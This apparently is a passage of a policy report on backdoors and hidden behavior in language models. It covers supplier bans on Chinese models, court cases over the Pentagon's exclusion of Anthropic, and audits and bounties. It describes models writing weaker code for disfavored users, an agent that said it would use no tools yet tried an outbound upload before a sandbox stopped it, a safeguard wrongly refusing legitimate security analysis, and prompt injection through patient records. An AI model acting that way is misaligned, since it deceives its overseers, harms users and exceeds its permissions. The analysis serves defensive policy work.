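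Whistleblowers can reveal a backdoor that no audit of the model can detect. The people who planted it know about it, and colleagues may have seen emails or odd instructions. Cryptographers suspected a backdoor in Dual EC, for example, but it took documents leaked by Edward Snowden to bear out their suspicions. Casper and colleagues recommend both protecting people who report violations from retaliation and rewarding them. Rewards may attract false accusations, so investigators need training records to check the claims. Neither protection nor rewards will help if the saboteur worked alone and told nobody.

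Governments could also pay outsiders who find a backdoor. A trigger is hard to find but easy to check once someone submits it, and the government pays nothing if nobody succeeds. The terms would have to exclude ordinary jailbreaks, which are much easier to find. Researchers would also need legal protection, because many companies' terms of service forbid these tests. About 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection in a 2024 open letter. If nobody claimed the reward, that would be weak evidence that a model has no backdoors, and it would not be evidence against undetectable ones.

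### Committing in advance to act

People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* includes a plan like this, which matches policies to different conditions. The evidence can be a jump in capability rather than harm. For example, Anthropic has asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*.

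For the hospital's model, a rule might look like this:

| Evidence | What it supports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams plant a new kind of backdoor in laboratory models | The attack is possible | Auditors add it to their tests within 90 days |
| A replay of the training doesn't match the released weights | Someone may have altered the model | Hospitals stop using the model until the developer explains the mismatch |
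| Two laboratories reproduce a trigger in the released model | The model has a backdoor | The regulator warns every user within a day and suspends high-stakes uses |
| Deaths in one group of patients pass a preset limit | Something is harming them, possibly the model | Doctors treat that group without the model during an investigation |

A single failed audit should lead to a closer look, not a suspension, because most of the models that failed in the earlier example were clean. Requiring two laboratories to reproduce a trigger also makes it harder for a competitor to get a model suspended with a false report.

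If a rule applies only once there is evidence of harm, developers may avoid looking for that evidence. The rule therefore also has to require them to run audits, keep records and report what they find.

An undetectable backdoor might not meet any of these conditions until it had hurt someone. The dose limits and doctors' approval therefore have to be in place from the first day, without waiting for evidence about the particular model.

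## Bans based on who made the model

Nobody can show that any supplier's models are free of hidden behavior, so a government that bans one supplier's models on that ground must also rely on facts about the supplier, namely its motives and the power a hostile state has over it. These facts can justify keeping a supplier out of systems where sabotage would do great harm, but they are a weaker reason to stop private companies from running downloaded weights on their own computers. In October 2026 the US government made public an order telling civilian agencies to remove the products of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the order doesn't bar private companies from using them.

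### The argument from supplier motive

The case for such a ban usually goes like this:

1. This supplier could plant a hidden behavior in its model.
2. A hostile state could compel it to do so.
3. No inspection can rule the hidden behavior out.
4. The harm would be grave.
5. The government should therefore exclude the supplier.

Tests can't rule out hidden behavior in any company's large language model, so this limit isn't a reason to ban one supplier rather than another. It only explains why a supplier under suspicion can't clear itself by passing tests. Opportunity doesn't distinguish suppliers much either, because anyone who trains a model could plant hidden behavior in it. The case for banning a particular supplier's models therefore depends on whether that supplier is more likely than others to do so, as estimated before any testing.

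For Chinese companies, the usual evidence is a 2017 law under which they "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work" (quoted in Fedasiuk 2026, *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*). The law doesn't show that anyone has ordered a company to plant a backdoor, but it makes a company less likely to refuse such an order. Other governments have power over their companies too, and China has accused the American chipmaker Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips. A hospital in a country on bad terms with Washington could use the same five steps against an American supplier. The answer depends on which countries are hostile to each other, and laboratory tests can't measure that.

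A state also has reasons not to plant a backdoor in weights that anyone can download. The file is permanent evidence, so if someone found the trigger ten years later, they could demonstrate it in public, and the country's whole AI industry would lose foreign customers. The state's own hospitals and ministries may also be running the same weights. A hosted service carries less risk for the saboteur, because the supplier can give one customer an altered model for an afternoon and then switch back. Given the same law and motive, a hosted service therefore warrants more suspicion than a downloaded model. A state that expected a war might still accept the risk of planting a backdoor in downloadable weights.

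A hostile state could also plant hidden behavior in a model without supplying the model itself. It could put poisoned text on the public web for American developers to collect, or recruit an employee at an American company. Excluding Chinese suppliers doesn't prevent either method, or hidden behavior that nobody planted.

The argument also leaves out the model that would replace the banned one. Suppose a buyer can choose a foreign model with a benefit of 10 or a domestic one that costs more, so its benefit is only 7. An official who starts with a 30% suspicion of the foreign supplier and 2% of the domestic one would lower these to about 15% and 0.85% after both models pass the audit from the earlier example. If hidden behavior could do 10 units of harm, as in the letter-writing tool, the foreign model has an expected net benefit of 8.5 and the domestic one 6.9. In the hospital, where safeguards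 cap the harm at 500, the foreign model's net benefit is −66 and the domestic one's is 2.75. The domestic model becomes the better choice once the possible harm exceeds about 21. So even an official who is very suspicious of a supplier has reason to exclude it only from some uses.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and Xiaomi

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company. Congress then wrote a ban into law. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and it regularly exchanges data with its maker. Officials feared that Russia could use this access with or without the company's help. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids.

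The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Kaspersky in November 2018. The government hadn't proved that the software contained a backdoor, and the court didn't require proof. The judges saw the law as a precaution, not a punishment. They reasoned that removing the software was reasonable because the chance of a compromise was not insignificant and the possible harm was large. This is close to the expected-harm rule, although the judges didn't quantify the chance or the harm. The ban also left Kaspersky free to sell to customers outside the federal government.

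The Commerce Department went further in June 2024 and generally prohibited Kaspersky's products in the United States. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the department based the ban on Russian law and the software's privileged access, not on how well the product performed. A chatbot on a Chinese server resembles this case fairly closely, since the supplier receives the customer's data and can change the product at any time. The comparison doesn't hold for a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection, because the supplier can do neither.

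Britain tried inspecting the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened and paid for a center in Banbury where security-cleared staff could examine the code, and a board led by a British intelligence official later oversaw the center. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Inspectors had found serious flaws in Huawei's engineering, and they couldn't reliably rebuild the software from its source to confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Without that confirmation, they could miss a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source, like the one Thompson's compiler inserted.

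British officials said they did not believe the flaws came from interference by the Chinese state. But an attacker can exploit a careless flaw as easily as a planted one, and nobody can prove that a flaw was deliberate. So the center gave Britain useful evidence about Huawei's competence but couldn't determine its loyalty.

Britain restricted Huawei without relying on evidence of a backdoor. In January 2020 the government kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the rest at 35%. That July it ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to use unfamiliar chips, which would make its equipment even harder to assess.

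A court can still demand evidence about the supplier, as one did in the case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a Chinese award to its founder, Lei Jun. In March a federal judge blocked the listing, finding that Xiaomi would probably win its case. The judge noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. The Pentagon gave up, and Xiaomi came off the list in May.

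The rulings on Kaspersky and Xiaomi are compatible because the courts considered different questions. In the Kaspersky case, the judges asked whether a law passed by Congress reasonably served a purpose other than punishment. In the Xiaomi case, an agency had to support a specific finding about military ties, and its evidence was thin. Neither ruling required the company to prove that its products were clean or the government to prove that they weren't. A government that wants to exclude an AI supplier should therefore expect to produce facts about the supplier's ownership, control and conduct, especially if an agency is acting without a new law.

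### The debate over Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot denied this. Officials then floated measures including a national emergency declaration to restrict dealings in Chinese models and a ban on their use in government systems.

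Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models through "malicious" distillation. If true, the accusation is some evidence about the companies' honesty, and so slightly relevant to their motives, but it doesn't show that their models contain hidden behavior.

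MacCarthy argues in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) that the government should test all capable models alike, wherever they come from. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could enter the US market, and regulators could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. MacCarthy points out that China already makes foreign developers pass its tests before they can serve the Chinese public.

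Testing all models the same way would expose favoritism toward domestic companies and catch a dangerous American model that a rule about Chinese models would not cover. But the tests MacCarthy lists measure what a model can do, so a model with a backdoor could pass them all. If officials have good evidence that one supplier is more likely than another to plant a backdoor, identical tests would not reduce that difference in risk. The government could keep the tests identical and also ask every supplier the same questions about ownership, legal obligations and training records.

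*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also calls for testing first, but as a basis for restrictions. It argues that a ban without published evidence "looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments." The article proposes a standard covering five things, including a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks and "the presence of backdoors," and calls them "all measurable." Under this standard, a model that passed "would be considered safe."

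That is true of jailbreaks but not of backdoors. An examiner can try a thousand known jailbreaks and count how many work, but for backdoors can count only how many planted ones an audit catches. Microsoft's 88% detection rate was for one simple kind of backdoor, and no such figure exists for the undetectable kind.

Suspecting a particular state helps the examiner a little, because Lamerton and Roger's questioning revealed a secret loyalty only when the examiner knew whom it served. An examiner checking a Chinese model for loyalty to Beijing therefore has a better chance of finding it than one looking for loyalty to anyone. The advantage disappears if the backdoor is a password that triggers one fixed act.

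### What tests of Chinese models have found

CAISI, the US government's testing center, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Fedasiuk adds that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI also found that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and that each new model does so more than the last.

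These are visible behaviors, and none of them is evidence of a backdoor. Weak refusals mainly endanger other people, whereas a backdoor endangers the user. For a hospital, the most important finding is that Chinese models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Someone who can write in a patient's record could then control the model without having planted a backdoor. A hospital has good reason to refuse a model that fails a test for this vulnerability, whichever country it comes from.

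The security company CrowdStrike reported a more suspicious pattern in November 2025. It asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and varied irrelevant details about the customer. When the request contained no politically sensitive words, about 19% of the programs had severe security flaws. The rate rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers couldn't have caused the difference.

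This counts as hidden behavior, since a programmer would have no reason to expect it, but it probably wasn't planted. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line might have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it wrote. The details also suggest it wasn't sabotage. China governs Tibet, so a Chinese saboteur would gain nothing from weakening control systems there, and an increase from 19% to 27% is too small and unreliable for most attacks.

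The US defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6, varying who the user appeared to be. According to the summary in SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for a user who seemed to work for the US government. The increase was about 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder.

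The security company Hirundo found a much smaller effect in Qwen3-Coder, which was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the companies gave the models different tasks and counted flaws differently. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment, and the gap disappeared. That fits CrowdStrike's side-effect hypothesis, but a planted behavior that relied on the same political associations would probably have disappeared too. Hirundo sells this kind of repair, so an independent laboratory should repeat the experiment.

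For a US agency, this is a better reason to avoid a model than the general possibility of a backdoor, and it holds whether or not anyone intended the effect. It is also evidence about particular models, so the same test could show that an American model has this fault and a Chinese one doesn't.

An incident in October 2026 looked more like a backdoor. In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Wes (2026) describes how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another Alibaba model, was supposed to write a rule for detecting attacks but instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud. The model had written in its visible reasoning that it wouldn't use any tools. The AI company Cohere was running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocked the connection.

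Check Point, a security company, replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), and Wes reports that the destination varied. A simple backdoor for stealing data would more likely always use an address its owner controls. A model that had seen a lot of code for Alibaba's cloud might make up the addresses by mistake. The replays can't rule out a subtler backdoor, but the sandbox worked even though no one knew which explanation was right.

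### Official measures through early December 2026

The DHS order against DeepSeek is dated July 24, 2026, but the department didn't make it public until October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it at length. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, including other companies' products built on its models, or ask for an exception. The order doesn't cover national security systems, but a law passed in December 2025 already required intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from some of them.

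Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's own apps and servers. The order notes that the servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to company systems, and that government employees might send sensitive data there. Researchers had also found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order's only claim about the models is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

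Because it says "may," that sentence is true of every model. If an American contractor runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, the points about data and Chinese servers no longer apply, and only that sentence and the supplier's exposure to Chinese law support the ban. Those two reasons may be enough for a government buyer with good alternatives, by the reasoning in the Kaspersky case. The order would be more persuasive if it gave separate reasons for banning the weights. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) quotes Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China opposes "the overstretching of the concept of national security."

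DHS used a 2018 supply-chain security law that isn't limited to Chinese companies. The first order under it, in 2025, kept the software company Acronis out of intelligence contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Since June 30, 2026, a separate rule has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with any company on its current list of Chinese military companies, and the rule becomes broader in June 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). It applies whatever the company sells, so a listed AI developer loses the contract even if nobody doubts its model.

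On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee published a report on American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models. The committees warn that the models' behavior may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." They compare the models to Huawei's equipment, which spread through rural American networks after a 2012 warning and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The comparison is a good argument for acting before a supplier becomes hard to remove, but it provides little evidence about whether the models contain backdoors. The report has no legal force.

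None of these measures prohibits a private company from running downloaded Chinese weights for its own customers. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in 2025, but officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked them, according to an Axios report cited in a Chinese state newspaper article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026).

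### How far a ban should reach

A government that accepts the argument from supplier motive still has to decide which uses to forbid.

| Scope | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| All use | Removes the supplier's models from every business that obeys | Saved copies, and derived models under other names |
| Government systems | Protects agencies and their data | Private power companies, hospitals and software suppliers |
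| Critical systems, public or private | Covers the uses where a backdoor would do most harm | Small harms across many ordinary uses |
| Hosted services, but not downloaded weights | Stops data going to the supplier, and silent changes to the model | Backdoors already in the weights |

A full ban would be hard to enforce. Fedasiuk notes that people can download Chinese models from dozens of places, and that a ban broad enough to be effective could cover thousands of versions made by developers with no connection to Chinese intelligence. Luria cites research finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base. The coding assistant Cursor and Thomson Reuters' in-house model are both built on Chinese models. Most businesses would probably still obey a ban, but they would lose the benefit of the models.

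Part of that benefit is defensive. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to use an American model to help analyze the intrusion, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A full ban would have removed that option.

Limits on government use are easier to justify, because a government, like any buyer, can choose its suppliers. Writing for the Atlantic Council, JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, opposes a general ban but accepts that agencies may decline to buy particular models. However, code from those models can still reach the government indirectly. A start-up might use a Chinese model to write a program that it later sells to a defense contractor. The agency could require a security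 review of the program, which would also catch flaws from other models.

A rule for critical systems follows most directly from the arithmetic, because it excludes the supplier only where the possible harm is large. The US Commerce Department set a precedent in January 2025 when it barred certain Chinese and Russian technology from internet-connected cars. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests a similar rule for AI, with test results helping to determine which models and uses it covers. The rule would have to define what counts as critical, which can be hard, as with the electricity company's demand forecasts. Regulators should also keep limits on what the remaining suppliers' models can do, because those models might have backdoors too.

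The rule for hosted services relies least on claims that can't be proven, because a request to a Chinese server plainly sends data to China. Fedasiuk says a single request to DeepSeek's V3 can contain up to 100,000 words, and recommends forbidding federal contractors from using any model that processes data within reach of a foreign adversary. Running the weights locally removes this problem only if the model can't send data out by itself. The Qwen incident shows why a company should also block outgoing connections that the model doesn't need.

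Each of these rules depends on buyers knowing which model they are running, and many don't. Townsend (2026) points out in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that a product with an American label can contain a Chinese base model. Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so one in the base model may survive in the relabeled product. If suppliers had to disclose the base model, a hospital could apply whatever limits it or its regulator had chosen. Suppliers could comply without proving anything about what the model might do.

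## When the unprovable negative becomes a pretext

No developer can prove that its model has no hidden behavior, so an official can accuse any company of hiding some, including a company the official wants to punish for another reason. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that its stated fear of sabotage appeared to be a pretext. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under a broader law, which applies even if the supplier means no harm. Although courts can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, they can check whether officials acted as if they believed it might. Developers can abuse the same uncertainty by arguing that nobody should ask them for evidence because it's impossible to prove a model clean.

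### An accusation that fits every company

When an official says that a model might have a backdoor, the developer can't refute the statement the way an engineer could refute a false claim about cracked bolts in a bridge, by inspecting them. Even clean tests don't count against the statement if the official has an undetectable backdoor in mind. The statement is also true of every large language model, so the official can choose which one to target.

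A pretext is a stated reason for an official act that differs from the real reason. Suppose an official bans a model because they mistakenly believe its maker can switch it off by remote control. This is an honest error, since the belief is the real reason for the ban, and the official should lift the ban once they learn the truth. An official who used the same claim as a pretext will look for another reason to keep the ban.

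Officials often have mixed motives, such as a real fear of sabotage and resentment of a company's criticism. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the rule American courts apply to mixed motives in free-speech cases. The company must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

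Judges can also reject an agency's explanation as contrived. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it didn't fit the evidence of how the department had made its decision. Officials may still favor one outcome from the start. In a 2022 case the Court accepted a decision that officials had favored from the start and that the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering.

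### The Pentagon's memo

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them publicly.

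On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

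The Pentagon wrote its risk analysis after these announcements. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, signed off on a four-page memo dated March 2, the next business day. The memo described Claude as a black box under a hostile party's control that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors." It also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3.

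The memo combined a checkable claim with an uncheckable one. Engineers can check whether a supplier has remote access to a model on a military network. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before installing.

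The government then narrowed its argument to a claim that evidence couldn't refute. In a court declaration of March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, a claim that evidence could refute. A week later, a second declaration discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly poison a future model.

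### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on the company's public criticism, and that punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond before acting.

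Several facts persuaded Lin that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic in years of working with it. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

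The government also told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. A buyer might keep negotiating with a supplier it distrusts in the hope that a contract will reduce the risk, but if officials believed what they told the court, a contract signed by Amodei would have done little to reassure them.

Lin gave some weight to the Pentagon's own tests because the government offered no evidence that they would miss a vulnerability. Experiments such as Lamerton and Roger's suggest that such tests easily could. The government could have submitted this research, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, so it wouldn't have justified singling out Anthropic. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that testing can rule out hidden behavior in Claude. It also leaves the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

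### The appeals court's ruling

Hegseth had also excluded Claude under a second law, the 2018 supply-chain act that the Department of Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Challenges to such exclusions go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

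The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. Lin read that law as aimed at covert attacks, not at a supplier's open position on contract terms. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

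The majority gave those verbs their broad dictionary meanings. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from CCIA, a technology trade association, "manipulate" can mean to arrange or control skillfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. Under those meanings, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

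Anthropic told the court that Claude has no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber." The point is good because a test of today's weights provides little assurance about next year's. Lin had answered it by noting that the Pentagon decides when to install each version. It can therefore test a new version and reject it if it refuses lawful orders. Testing won't reliably reveal a refusal hidden behind a trigger, but the Pentagon has that problem with every supplier.

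The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. This is plausible for the exclusion, since Anthropic's restrictions were old but Hegseth's policy of demanding "any lawful use" in every AI contract dated only from January. The explanation fits the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors less well, because the posts announcing them attacked the company's "arrogance" and called it "woke." Lin's case included those measures, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion and said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition.

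Henderson read the 2018 act much as Lin had read the older law. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate and deceptive subversion because the verbs next to it include "sabotage." She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the May hearing, she called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

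Under the broad reading, an official who wants to exclude a supplier for enforcing its contract terms has less need of a pretext, because the official no longer has to suggest that the supplier might be a saboteur. This is more candid but gives officials more power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on November 20 that the court would probably agree. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

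### The case for the Pentagon

A military buyer has good reason to want a supplier it trusts, because it can't inspect the product well enough to do without trust. Suppose a rival model is nearly as good as Claude, so switching loses 1 unit of benefit, and a hidden behavior in wartime could do 10,000 units of harm. Switching is worthwhile if the rival is even 0.01 percentage points less likely to have one. No audit can measure such a small difference, so the buyer has to rely on judgment.

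Anthropic's position was also some evidence of motive, because a company with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons has a reason to build a model that performs badly in them. But a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections first, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The strongest version of the government's argument doesn't depend on sabotage. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize officials and decline their business. A commander does need to know before a battle whether a system will follow instructions.

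Judges are also badly placed to estimate such risks. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Both descriptions also fit any model the Pentagon might buy instead.

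These arguments support letting the Pentagon stop buying Claude for military systems, but not the government-wide ban. The Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in March that the ban would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The arguments support the boycott even less, and the government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for it. Deference also has a limit, because a judge who can't estimate the chance of a backdoor can still check whether a risk analysis was written before the decision it was supposed to inform.

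### China's accusation against Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either feature.

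Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and that building in such features would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia couldn't prove that every circuit was free of them, just as Anthropic can't prove that no input triggers hidden behavior in Claude.

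The accusation came at a convenient time for China. The United States had blocked H20 sales in April and announced in mid-July that it would allow them again. China wanted its companies to buy more Chinese chips, and officials reportedly later discouraged purchases of the H20, especially for government work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said on television that America wouldn't sell China even its third-best chips, which reportedly offended Chinese leaders.

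But China's suspicion had some basis. A bill introduced in Congress that May would have required location checks in advanced chips for export, and the NSA's role in the Dual EC random-number generator showed that an American agency had been willing to weaken technology others relied on. The regulator might have been both sincerely worried and glad of a reason to help Chinese chipmakers.

### Questions that separate precaution from pretext

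An official's private thoughts are hard to prove, but six questions about the official's reasons and conduct can help. The table applies them to both cases.

| Question | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a reason specific to this supplier? | A weak one: its open objections to two uses | A moderate one: US proposals to track exported chips |
| Do officials treat equally opaque rivals alike? | No, though they conceded that Claude was no riskier | Unclear; the regulator publicly summoned only Nvidia |
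| Did the concern predate the dispute? | No record of it before the dispute became public | The summons came about two weeks after the US reopened sales |
| Did officials weigh milder measures? | The record in Lin's case discusses none | They began with a mild one, a request for an explanation |
| Does their conduct match the alarm? | No; they said a new contract was "very close" | Partly; they announced no recall of chips already in use |
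| Could any evidence lift the measure? | They never said what would; Hegseth refused to reconsider in June | They asked for proof but published no standard for it |

The first two questions matter most for hidden behavior, because an official can't answer them by pointing out that nobody can prove a model is free of it. The WTO's judges similarly refused to treat "theoretical uncertainty" about hormones as a risk. Equal treatment allows for relevant differences between suppliers. A government that excludes a supplier under a hostile state's control, as the United States did with Kaspersky, can explain why it treats a domestic rival differently.

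The question about timing can mislead, because a dispute sometimes reveals a real danger, as when a supplier threatens to cut off a customer. Officials should then be able to say what they learned. In his memo, Michael cited an executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

If the last question covered only tests of the model, a sincere official could fail it, because no test should change the mind of someone who fears an undetectable backdoor. The official should still be able to name other evidence that would count, such as a full replay of the training or safeguards that cap the harm. An official who says that nothing would count is treating suspicion as permanent.

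An official in a hurry may skip several steps at once, so six bad answers are not six independent pieces of evidence. A careful official using a pretext could pass most of the test by writing a better memo. The questions work best on measures that officials take quickly and in anger.

These answers make pretext the best explanation for the broad measures against Anthropic. A narrower decision to stop using Claude in weapons systems would have been much easier to defend. The evidence on Nvidia fits mixed motives at least as well as pretext. However, the Chinese regulator has disclosed far less than the American court forced the Pentagon to disclose, and a government that never has to produce its records will look better on several of these questions than one that does.

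### Developers who misuse the same argument

An audit can benefit the public even if it can't prove that any single model is clean, so a developer who argues that regulators should stop asking for tests because none can provide that proof is wrong. In the hospital example, suppose a regulator approves 1,000 models without an audit, each with a benefit of 10, a 2% chance of hidden behavior and harm capped at 500. The total benefit and the expected harm are both 10,000. If the regulator approves only the 939 models that pass the audit, the benefit falls to 9,390 but the expected harm falls to 4,000. This leaves the public 5,390 units better off, before subtracting the cost of the audit.

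A developer might also cite the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable to argue that nobody could have found one in its model. But the known undetectable backdoors require control over the training process or the finished weights. If the model has one, it probably came from someone inside the company, from an intruder, or from the maker of a base model the company chose. That is a reason to give an investigator access to the training records.

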